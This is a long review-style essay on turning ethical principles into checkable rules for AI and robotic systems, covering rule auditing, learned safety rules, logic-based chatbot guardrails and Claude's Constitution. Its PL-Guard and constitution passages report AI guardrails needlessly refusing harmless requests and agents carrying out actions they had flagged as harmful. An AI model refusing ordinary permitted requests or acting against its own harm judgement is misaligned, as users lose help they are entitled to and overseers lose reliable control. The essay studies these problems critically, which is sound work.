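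Rules may still conflict even when the checker finds no conflicts, because the method for conflicts that depend on the situation misses one class of them, which Feng and colleagues describe but don't address. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts first and checking for redundancy last, because conflicts affect the redundancy results. For example, if no permitted sequence contains a request from a dressed user, then any rule about such requests is vacuously satisfied and counts as redundant.

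An auditor should also hesitate before deleting a redundant rule. A data protection law and a patient's wish for privacy may forbid the same disclosure, so one of the two rules is redundant today. But if the law changes to allow the disclosure, the rule based on the patient's wish will still be needed to forbid it.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version of the tool that highlights the clauses responsible for each fault, so that a lawyer or nurse can see what to discuss. They still have to decide how to resolve it. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect that allows only partial tracking. One rule now forbids outdoor tracking and another requires the system to continue what it has started, so the controller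 can't follow both. The checker can find this conflict because it follows from the rules, but a person has to decide whether withdrawn consent should end the monitoring at once, even if the patient has a weak heart and is halfway up a hill.

The checks for over-restriction and insufficiency depend even more on people, who have to supply lists of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Feng and colleagues inadvertently show this by using the same statement, that a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, both as a privacy concern that the rules fail to prevent and as a desirable behaviour that the rules rightly allow. The checker finds much the same sequence both times, so whether it has found a fault depends entirely on which list the statement came from.

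### Enforcing the rules while a robot works

Once the rules have passed a logic audit, a program can apply them while the robot runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program monitors the robot's surroundings, works out which rule applies and instructs the robot to follow it. In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the program always gave the expected instruction, and the whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average.

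The expected instructions came from the rules, so these tests show that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are good. One of the mealtime rules shows the difference. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them, with three exceptions: it gently wakes a patient who is asleep, leaves a patient in REM sleep alone and informs a nurse, and alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of low blood sugar. In this design, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. For a patient at risk of low blood sugar, the result is as follows.

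| The patient is | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Awake | Remind the patient to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wake the patient gently, and alert a nurse if this takes more than five minutes |
| In REM sleep | Alert a nurse |

The rule has the robot alert a nurse immediately only if the patient is in REM sleep. Probably nobody intended this, but the rule contains no contradiction and the program would pass any number of tests of this kind. The robot's ordinary software might alert a nurse anyway, and De Sanctis and colleagues say that software should handle severe physical problems during exercise. A separate rule for low blood sugar would be safer than relying on that software.

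De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they count the robot's state as ethically acceptable when the situation triggers none of them. They recognise that incomplete rules can leave the robot in an unacceptable state. The monitoring program can't detect this, because a danger that no rule covers triggers nothing and the state still counts as acceptable.

To check adequacy, the team interviewed four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. They changed the rules as a result, for example by adding one for patients who complain of being tired. The four researchers disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it expressed respect for autonomy, and one thought it only stated a legal requirement, which is the view the team adopted. The robot behaves the same way on either view, but the difference would matter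 if the law later allowed sharing without consent. A nurse or patient might have raised other concerns, such as how a robot's encouragement feels to someone several days into physiotherapy.

### A proof about COMPAS

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) use a theorem prover to assess COMPAS, the risk-assessment program from the Wisconsin sentencing case. They write five properties that an ethical risk-assessment system should have, using a logic that combines obligation and permission with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They check these properties against recorded data about defendants. COMPAS satisfies the two about assessing people with earlier offences and allowing appeals but fails the other three, so they conclude that it is not ethical.

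COMPAS may well be unfair, but this proof doesn't show it, because of how the predicates get their truth values. Here are four of the predicates.

| Predicate | True in the data when |
|---|---|
| The system considers this person's sensitive attributes | The person is African-American |
| The system assesses this person's risk | The person's recidivism field is 1, meaning a later offence |
| The system labels this person a recidivist | The risk score is 5 or more |
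| The system permits this person to appeal | The risk category is "High" |

One failed property is that the system ought to carry out its assessments without using sensitive attributes. In their proof, Priya and Rao encode it as a plain implication that has to hold for everyone:

Assesses(i) ← ¬UsesSensitive(i)

Given the columns in the table, this means that everyone who isn't African-American reoffended. A single white defendant who didn't reoffend makes it false. The prover correctly reports a failure, but the failure is unrelated to whether COMPAS uses race.

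Another failed property goes wrong before any data come in. It is meant to forbid labelling people as recidivists because of sensitive attributes, and its formula is:

¬P(Labelled(i) ← UsesSensitive(i))

Here P means "it is permitted that". In standard deontic logic, forbidding an implication is the same as requiring it to be false, so the formula is equivalent to:

O(UsesSensitive(i) ∧ ¬Labelled(i))

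The system therefore ought to use everyone's sensitive attributes and label nobody a recidivist. The first requirement is the opposite of what Priya and Rao intend. Replacing the arrow with "and" would instead forbid the system from both using sensitive attributes and applying the label. But with the same column for race, that rule would forbid a high score for any African-American defendant, whatever their record.

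Checking whether someone received a score "because" of their race requires comparing it with the score the same person would have received if only their race had been different. Priya and Rao define fairness this way elsewhere in the paper, but the data contain only one score per person, so they don't allow this comparison. Someone with access to the program could make it by changing one answer and running the program again, which isn't possible with a patient who has already taken a tablet.

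Priya and Rao say that their results come from example datasets and aren't claims about deployed systems. An outsider can find these faults only because the paper also prints the list of columns, instead of reporting only "verified with a theorem prover".

### Sharing the logic but not the data

Hospitals met the same problem decades ago with Arden Syntax, a language for medical rules. Each rule is a small module for one decision, such as whether to warn a doctor about a test result. The designers hoped that hospitals would share these modules instead of each writing their own. George Hripcsak and colleagues explained the design in *Rationale for the Arden Syntax* (1994).

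A module that warns about warfarin could look roughly like this, where the INR is a measure of how slowly the patient's blood clots:

inr := read last {the hospital's own database query}

if inr > 4 then conclude true

Any hospital can use the second line, but it can't use the first until somebody writes a query for the hospital's database between the curly braces, because the standard doesn't specify what goes there. People who work with the language call this the "curly braces problem".

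The query may hide important differences between hospitals. One hospital's "last" result may be the most recent blood sample, and another's the most recent entry, which could be an old result entered late. One may include readings from a patient's own testing device and another may leave them out. Both hospitals could therefore use the same rule, yet only one would warn the doctor. An auditor who approved the module at the first hospital has learned little about its inputs at the second.

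Later work on the standard has tried to replace the braces with references to a common data model called FHIR. This helps with names and formats, but an antibiotic will still be missing from the list of current medicines if the clinic that prescribed it never sent the record.

In the draft rule, whatever supplies Harms(d), Reversible(d) and Overseen(d) is the equivalent of the braces. An input audit would sample evenings, find out independently what was true of each (for example, by asking patients and pharmacies what the patients were taking), and compare this with the values the program received. This audit has to be repeated in every clinic and whenever a clinic changes its software. No audit of the logic would detect the penicillin allergy record that a clinic lost in such a change.

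### A rule that omits its reason

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), William Clancey described his attempt to teach medical students with these rules. One rule prohibits giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is correct, but nothing in the program explains it. Clancey supplied the missing steps: the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth, this discolours the teeth, and discolouration is an undesirable change to the body.

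Without the reason, nobody can tell when to break the rule or what evidence would change it. If a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work, stained teeth are clearly the lesser harm. Studies of doxycycline, a drug of the same family, have not found such staining after short courses, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends it for children of any age with Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which can kill within days. Someone who doesn't know that the rule is about teeth can't see why those studies matter, only that the recommendation contradicts the rule.

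Clancey also found reasons hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule for meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there mainly to keep the program from asking whether a small child drinks, rather than for a medical reason, and it relies on a fact about the world that appears nowhere in the rules. An editor who swapped the two conditions would change the program's behaviour without changing the rule's logic.

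The tetracycline rule exists because of the duty not to harm, but it doesn't mention harm. To judge whether the rules are adequate, an auditor therefore also needs a note on each one that gives the harm it guards against, how likely and how serious that harm is, and what the rule-writer was prepared to give up to prevent it. For "hold the warfarin for a day after a new antibiotic", the note would be that the rule-writer accepted a slightly higher risk of a clot to prevent a bleed. A doctor could then recognise a patient for whom that is the wrong choice, such as one with a mechanical heart valve, who is at particular risk of clots.

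Rules can also be inadequate because of what they imply together, as two of Priya and Rao's axioms show. One states that if an external program can explain an AI system's decisions, the system is ethical. Another states that an ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that any system becomes permanently fair once an external program can explain its decisions. The two axioms don't contradict each other, so a consistency check would pass them. An auditor can find the fault by deriving their consequences and asking whether anybody believes them.

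Translating a requirement from ordinary language creates a similar gap. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very uncertain, so the exact figures may change. But they also note that such translations are usually well formed, and a logic audit can't catch a well-formed rule that has the wrong meaning.

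### When different people encode the same law

There is little direct evidence on how well people turn ethical principles into code, but researchers have run experiments with legislation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2016), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that issues speeding tickets, a task that seems to need no interpretation. Every programmer had the same speed limits and the same record of a car's speed, which the researchers had made during an hour's commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

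The programmers disagreed about questions that a speed limit doesn't settle, such as how far over the limit counts as speeding and whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds. Those told to enforce the letter of the law issued far more tickets than those told to enforce its intent. A third group received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their programs still differed, but by less.

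In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues asked people with legal training to separately convert the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into machine-executable code. The participants' versions became significantly more similar when the researchers added manual and automated checks that the code followed the programming language's conventions. So part of the disagreement came from coding style. The rest came from the law, where some sentences were grammatically ambiguous and some terms depended on other parts of the Act or on other texts. The researchers think lawyers can resolve many of these difficulties by working out how a court would read the provision. Others can't be resolved in advance because they depend on facts that nobody has yet.

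A clinic's rule could easily have the first kind of problem. In "hold the dose if the patient takes an antibiotic or a painkiller that interacts with warfarin", it is unclear whether "that interacts with warfarin" applies to antibiotics too. If it doesn't, the assistant withholds the dose for every antibiotic, including harmless ones.

Nel Escher, Jeffrey Bilik and colleagues, in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), studied how programmers and lawyers work together. Fifteen teams tried to turn a bankruptcy statute into software that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to apply the law more harshly than it requires. The legal experts didn't prevent this, because the two professions misunderstood each other about the task. None of the teams recognised the errors in their own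 tools. This last finding matters most for an audit, because it suggests that people who write rules are poorly placed to judge them.

These results apply only partly to ethics. Law has an official text and courts that can declare one reading correct, so researchers can mark a team's answer as wrong. The duty not to harm has no such text or court, which probably makes independent teams disagree more and means that nobody can calculate an error rate like the one for a legal tool. However, a clinic can write its own rule in simple words and change them when they cause trouble, while a statute's wording is fixed and full of references to other sections. Bankruptcy law and speeding tickets also differ from bedside care, and the people in these studies had hours or days for the task instead of months. The studies' figures therefore don't apply to ethical rules, but the source of the disagreement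 does, because programmers fill gaps in any instruction and seldom notice that they have made a choice.

A clinic could use this by having two teams encode its principle separately. With ten yes-or-no features, a program can compare the teams' verdicts on all 1,024 patterns. If they differ on 60, people can discuss those 60 cases, each of which the principle left partly open. Both teams may still be wrong where they agree, for example if neither thought of St John's wort.

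## Can people, cases or language models supply the link?

A clinic that can't agree on a bridge rule might try to avoid writing one by asking clinicians whether an action breaches the duty not to harm, having a program learn a rule from cases that ethicists have judged, or leaving the question to a language model. A person or program still has to make the judgement about harm, and researchers have measured how well some of these approaches work.

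### Asking physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALUEPRISM, a test of how physicians and language models weigh the four principles of bioethics. It contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Eight tags per dilemma record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards each principle. In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. According to the tags, holding the patient promotes nonmaleficence and beneficence but violates autonomy and justice.

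Eight physicians tagged the dilemmas again, without seeing the original tags or each other's, to test how far the tags depend on who assigns them. Two physicians tagged each of 43 dilemmas, and three tagged each of the other seven. On average, two physicians gave the same tag 59.0% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there are only three tags to choose from. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

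α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chandak and colleagues used a version that treats a disagreement between "promotes" and "violates" as larger than one between "neutral" and either. The physicians' alpha was 0.527. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for reliable data and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

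Physicians disagreed in 41% of all comparisons. In 83% of these disagreements (about 34% of all comparisons), one physician thought that an option left a principle unaffected and the other thought that it promoted or violated the principle. In the remaining 17% (about 7% of all comparisons), one thought that the option promoted the principle and the other thought that it violated it. Disagreement over whether a principle is involved is a problem for rule-writers, because a bridge rule has to specify when an action falls under the principle.

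These figures cover all four principles together, so agreement about nonmaleficence alone could be higher or lower. The dilemmas are meant to be hard, and physicians would probably agree more about an ordinary evening dose of warfarin. But two other facts would tend to raise the measured agreement. The eight physicians had helped build or approve the test, and reviewers had already rejected 60 of 110 candidate dilemmas, some because the conflict didn't clearly fit the four principles.

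The disagreement is large enough to change results. Chandak and colleagues infer a decision-maker's priorities from the tags on the chosen options, so someone who often picks options that promote autonomy at the expense of other principles gets a high weight for autonomy. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the eight physicians' tags, the highest-ranked principle stayed the same for six of twelve language models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only two.

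Part of the trouble may be the definition of nonmaleficence. In the test, an option violates nonmaleficence if it introduces, perpetuates or fails to prevent foreseeable harm. Beauchamp and Childress count preventing harm as beneficence instead, so a physician who agrees with them could see that an option leaves a patient in danger and still call it neutral towards nonmaleficence. The test's broader definition is easier to defend for a doctor, who has taken responsibility for her patient, than for a passer-by.

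Under this definition, giving warfarin violates nonmaleficence if the patient will foreseeably bleed, and so does withholding it if she will foreseeably have a clot. VALUEPRISM excludes dilemmas in which both options violate the same principle, because that principle then gives no reason to choose between them. The evening dose therefore couldn't appear in the test if both giving and withholding it were tagged as violating nonmaleficence.

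### Learning a rule from judged cases

Instead of asking people about every action, a clinic could ask them about a few and let a program find the rule behind their answers. Inductive logic programming does this. The program receives background knowledge *B*, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for a rule *H* that meets two conditions, where ⊨ means "entails" and ∪ means "together with":

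- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example *e*
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example *e*

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends the method for ethics because ethical examples are scarce and people can read and correct the resulting rules.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used it with Chris Armen in *MedEthEx* (2006). Their program advises on only one dilemma, whether a health care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 for each of three duties, nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, depending on how far it satisfies or violates that duty. The program uses judged cases to learn when one option is preferable to the other.

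In two of the cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The right answer for training was to accept his decision if he refuses because of long-held religious beliefs, and to try again if he refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines. The program learned from four of the dilemma's 18 possible combinations of scores, and its rule then gave the answer that ethicists favoured in the other 14.

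Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, report the rule that the Andersons' work produced. In the notation of the draft rule, it is roughly:

Challenge(p) ← ¬FullyAutonomous(p) ∧ (ViolatesNonmaleficence(p) ∨ SeverelyViolatesBeneficence(p))

A worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. If a patient refuses her warfarin because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, the assistant should remind her that she hasn't. If she understands the danger and still refuses, the rule gives no reason to press her.

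The program learned this rule from only four cases, and nobody had to write it by hand. But nonmaleficence is one of the rule's conditions, so the program has learned how to weigh the principles, not which actions fall under them. Somebody still has to read the patient's notes and decide whether accepting her refusal scores −1 or 0 for nonmaleficence, which is the step a bridge rule was supposed to supply.

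The Andersons later built *GenEth* (2014), which can handle more than one dilemma. An ethicist describes cases to the program, names the features that matter in each and states which action is right, and the program works out a principle that fits the answers. To test it, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, including medication reminders. The ethicists chose the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. That is a good result, but one of the five was the project's own ethicist, and some questions repeated cases from the training. People had also already described the test cases in terms of the relevant features, so the results are little evidence of whether the program could recognise those features in a home.

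### Whose intuitions does the rule contain?

Hooker and Kim object that learning from ethicists' answers turns moral intuitions into code without justifying them. They discuss another of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient declines a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. The system can notify an overseer or leave the matter alone, and neither option harms him.

| Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
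|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons treat "don't notify" as correct, following a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Hooker and Kim looked in the book for a reason why notifying violates autonomy and found only Buchanan and Brock's opinion. In Hooker and Kim's account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with what she plans to do. The patient may prefer that nobody tell the overseer, but that preference doesn't count as a plan. Notifying the overseer would violate his autonomy if it led the institution to withdraw privileges he planned to use, unless he had agreed to this beforehand.

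They add that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and that ethicists may do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. When experts disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine choose. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice. That reply is convincing for warfarin, because an assistant that waits for ethicists to agree withholds the tablet in the meantime.

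They also argue that the scores can't protect an individual against a crowd. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as +1, violating her autonomy must count as −10,001 to prevent this, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a serious problem for any program that adds up scores, but less serious for the learned rule, which doesn't add scores and under which a worker should never challenge a fully autonomous decision, however large the benefit.

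Hooker and Kim would derive rules from consistency requirements, whose test propositions people can check against facts. Their method may also depend on intuition. Many people would say that reporting a patient against his wishes wrongs him, and would take the opposite verdict as evidence against the theory. A critic can at least trace the learned rule to its training cases and say which answer she rejects.

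### Learning safety rules for AI agents

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies inductive logic programming to AI agents that run code or control household robots. It starts with safety rules that experts wrote and recordings of agents at work that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The system collects the recordings that the rules classify wrongly and looks for predicates that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then tries small changes to the rules and keeps the best one. It repeats this process until no change helps, the rules reach a target score or it reaches a limit on rounds.

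In their worked example, the starting rule flags every script that contacts a network. This wrongly flags nine scripts that fetch software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. It also misses a script that sends passwords to an outside computer by an unusual route, so the program adds a second rule:

Unsafe(s) ← NetworkCall(s) ∧ ¬PackageManager(s)

Unsafe(s) ← ReadsCredentials(s) ∧ ExternalHost(s)

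Ma and colleagues compare methods by F1 score, which is high only if most flagged recordings are unsafe and most unsafe recordings are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Agents that run code | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules, unchanged | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| A language model with ten labelled examples | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| The same search without inductive logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
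| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

Rules written by experts can need a lot of correction. For code, the experts' rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one danger, while for robots they raised no false alarms but missed 35 dangers.

The figures for AutoSpec may be too favourable. Ma and colleagues describe the test recordings as separate from those used for learning, but the robot results cover all 52 unsafe recordings in the dataset, so the two sets apparently overlap. In a further test on the 30% of tasks they had set aside, AutoSpec scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. By that measure, AutoSpec isn't clearly better than the language model at judging robots, although their scores come from different recordings. The safe code recordings also came from an AI model that was told to avoid triggering the security predicates, which probably made it easier for those predicates to separate safe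 recordings from unsafe ones.

Developers chose the predicates that AutoSpec uses, 16 to 24 in each domain, and each is a small hand-written program. Some already contain a judgement about harm, such as whether a robot is near a "danger zone" or is handling a "fragile" object. AutoSpec can combine these predicates in new ways, but it can't classify a laptop as fragile unless someone has specified that it is.

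A fixed set of predicates also limits what any learning method can achieve. If two recordings have the same predicate values and different labels, every rule over those predicates gets at least one of them wrong. For the dispenser, this could happen if the library had no predicate for medicines from other clinics. Ma and colleagues suggest treating cases that remain unresolved as a sign that the library needs a new predicate. That would help, but it wouldn't identify the missing predicate, so a pharmacist would still have to find out about the antibiotic.

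The labels are also harder to obtain in medicine. A reviewer can see that an agent deleted the wrong folder, but if a patient bleeds after taking a tablet, a reviewer who labels the dose unsafe is guessing what would have happened without it.

The learned rules were at least easy to modify. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each system, giving AutoSpec's rules an average of 4.83 out of 5 and the language model 2.73. With the rules, they could suggest an exact change and predict its effect.

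### Letting a language model judge the facts

Someone still has to determine which predicates are true of each new action, and much of the evidence is ordinary text, such as a doctor's letter or what the patient said at supper. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, give this part of the work to a language model and leave the reasoning to a logic program. Their system checks a chatbot's replies against a policy. For each predicate in the policy, such as "the request is harmful", the language model has to answer "True" or "False". The system reads off the probability *q* that the model assigns to each word and calculates:

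P(predicate) = q(True) ÷ (q(True) + q(False))

A program in ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, combines the results. In one example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refused. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the request was harmless despite its wording. A rule in the policy counts refusing a harmless request as a mistake, so the probability of a mistake is 0.867 × 0.621, or about 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommended answering.

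Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if the two facts are independent. Suppose a dispenser's policy has one predicate for an interacting antibiotic and another for a raised risk of bleeding, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6 based on the same letter. If the two predicates are always true or false together, the chance that both hold is 0.6, but multiplication gives 0.36 and the system lets the dose go ahead. A rule-writer would have to notice the connection and write it into the program.

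Chatterji and colleagues tested four set-ups on 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless requests sound dangerous, like the one about the balloon.

| Set-up | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited | Harmful requests answered with usable guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot with the policy in its prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge, followed by a revised reply | 5.2% | 6.0% |
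| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard gave harmful guidance once, compared with 12 times when the language model was the judge, but it refused or limited 36 harmless requests, compared with 13. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to help with a crime than to refuse an innocent question, which the logic doesn't determine. For a medicine dispenser, needless refusals can be as dangerous as mistaken approvals. These figures are estimates because another language model marked the replies. The chatbot and the judge were both Phi-3, a small model from 2024.

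In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model gave a probability of only 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was, so the logic program put the probability of a violation at 0.006 and allowed the reply. The program's inference was correct, but the probabilities it received were too low. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding predicates, such as one for whether the user has permission to see the record. They also point out that the reply only directed the user to the proper government office, which is arguably safe. If so, the system was right to allow it and the test had mislabeled it.

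An auditor can at least find the number that caused a decision, which is harder with a judge that returns only a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. But the numbers aren't calibrated, so nobody knows whether statements the model scores at 0.6 are true about 60% of the time. To find out, a clinic would need a set of cases with known answers.

The rules that connect the predicates to a violation still came from people. Chatterji and colleagues wrote the policies by hand, with help from a language model, and checked them. Increasing the number of predicates in a policy from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from four to one and mistaken refusals from 41 to 36, but using 24 brought no further improvement. These differences are small and might not appear with another set of requests.

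PL-Guard also returns its recommendation to the chatbot, which writes the final reply and may not follow it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that identified an action as harmful and carried it out anyway. A dispenser could avoid this if the logic program controlled the lock directly.

### Letting a language model write the missing premise

A language model can also write the rules themselves. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tests this on 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. A language model translates all three into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

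The researchers wanted to know whether the choice of logic matters. People readily infer "you may submit the assignment" from "you must submit the assignment". Standard deontic logic includes this inference as Oφ → Pφ (whatever is obligatory is permitted). In first-order logic, the ordinary logic of predicates, someone has to add it as a premise. A third option, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, is a logic for duties that arise after a breach. It writes "ψ is obligatory given φ" as O(ψ/φ).

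| Logic | Arguments verified, GPT-4o | Arguments verified, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.8% | 42.7% | 2.9% and 3.9% |
| Standard deontic | 77.7% | 76.7% | 1.9% and 7.8% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% | 61.2% | 5.8% and 19.4% |

Changing the logic made far more difference than changing the model. First-order logic did best on common-sense arguments but worse on ethical ones, so no single logic was best throughout. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer syntax errors.

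One of the bioethical arguments resembles the warfarin case. A patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat him. With GPT-4o, only the logic of Carmo and Jones produced a valid explanation. The model added a premise that the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous, and the derivation went roughly like this:

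1. O(Treat/¬Autonomous): if the refusal isn't autonomous, treatment is obligatory.
2. ¬Autonomous: his refusal isn't autonomous, because he is confused.
3. O(Treat): treatment is obligatory.

Line 1 is a bridge rule, which a language model wrote because the proof needed it. Most people would accept it in this case, but the theorem prover checked only that line 3 follows and that the premises don't contradict each other. The procedure starts with a conclusion and looks for premises that entail it, so a model could also supply a bad premise for a bad conclusion. The 77.7% is the share of arguments for which the system found a valid derivation, and it doesn't measure whether the moral advice was sound. Farjami and colleagues state that they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases.

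A language model could still save a rule-writer time if used with care. If the clinic's staff agree that the assistant should ring the nurse when a feverish patient refuses her tablet, a model could propose a premise that would justify this. The staff could then discuss whether they accept that premise for other patients.

### Leaving the principle in prose

One can also give a language model the principles in ordinary language and let it apply them. Anthropic does much of this with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. As Chandak and colleagues note, the considerations it gives the models to weigh include people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. These come close to the four principles of bioethics, and the document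 gives no formula for combining them.

Askell and colleagues concede that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they generally prefer judgement because it can adapt to new cases. Rule-writers can't foresee every situation, and a rule can do damage when a model follows it where it doesn't serve its purpose. They also worry that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as recommending professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

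The constitution generally prefers judgement to rules, but it makes exceptions where mistakes would be so harmful that predictability matters more, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These apply to flagrant cases and leave unclear ones to judgement. They restrict only what the model itself does and don't require it to prevent anything, so it can always obey all of them at once by refusing.

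A home-care assistant that must both avoid causing harm and prevent it can't rely on that last feature. "Never cause a bleed" and "never let a clot form" can conflict, and refusing to act may break the second rule. A short list of prohibitions can be consistent for a chatbot partly because somebody else usually bears the consequences of its refusals.

The argument against prose principles is that an outsider can't inspect the model's judgements in advance. An auditor can search hand-written rules for gaps and conflicts, but she has to test a prose principle by giving the model cases and reading its answers.

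Language models' answers may be fairly steady. Chandak and colleagues put each of their 50 dilemmas to twelve models ten times. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. When they reworded the dilemmas for three models, fewer than 9% of the decisions changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original wording. So the loss of predictability may be smaller than critics of principles written in prose expect, though an auditor would have to repeat the tests for each new version of a model.

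Consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. The models were about as consistent on dilemmas that divided a panel of 25 physicians as on the others. Four of the models gave autonomy a weight between 6% and 13%, compared with 44% for the panel. If a clinic's physicians differ, a patient can ask for a second opinion, but a clinic that installs one of those four models applies the same priorities to every patient. Nobody wrote those priorities down, so the patient's daughter couldn't have objected to them beforehand.

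The models' explanations are also weaker evidence of how a verdict was reached than the draft rule's derivation, because they may not give the verdict's actual grounds. They did usually mention values on both sides of a dilemma, which the draft rule cannot do.

An assistant could combine fixed rules with judgement, as the constitution does, and the stated reasons for fixed rules suggest where to use them. An overdose of warfarin can kill, so the clinic could set a fixed rule that the dispenser stays locked until both clinics' medicine lists have been retrieved. How to speak to a frightened patient who has just refused her tablet depends on her tone of voice, her history and what she said a minute ago. A language model may handle that better than any list of conditions the clinic could write.
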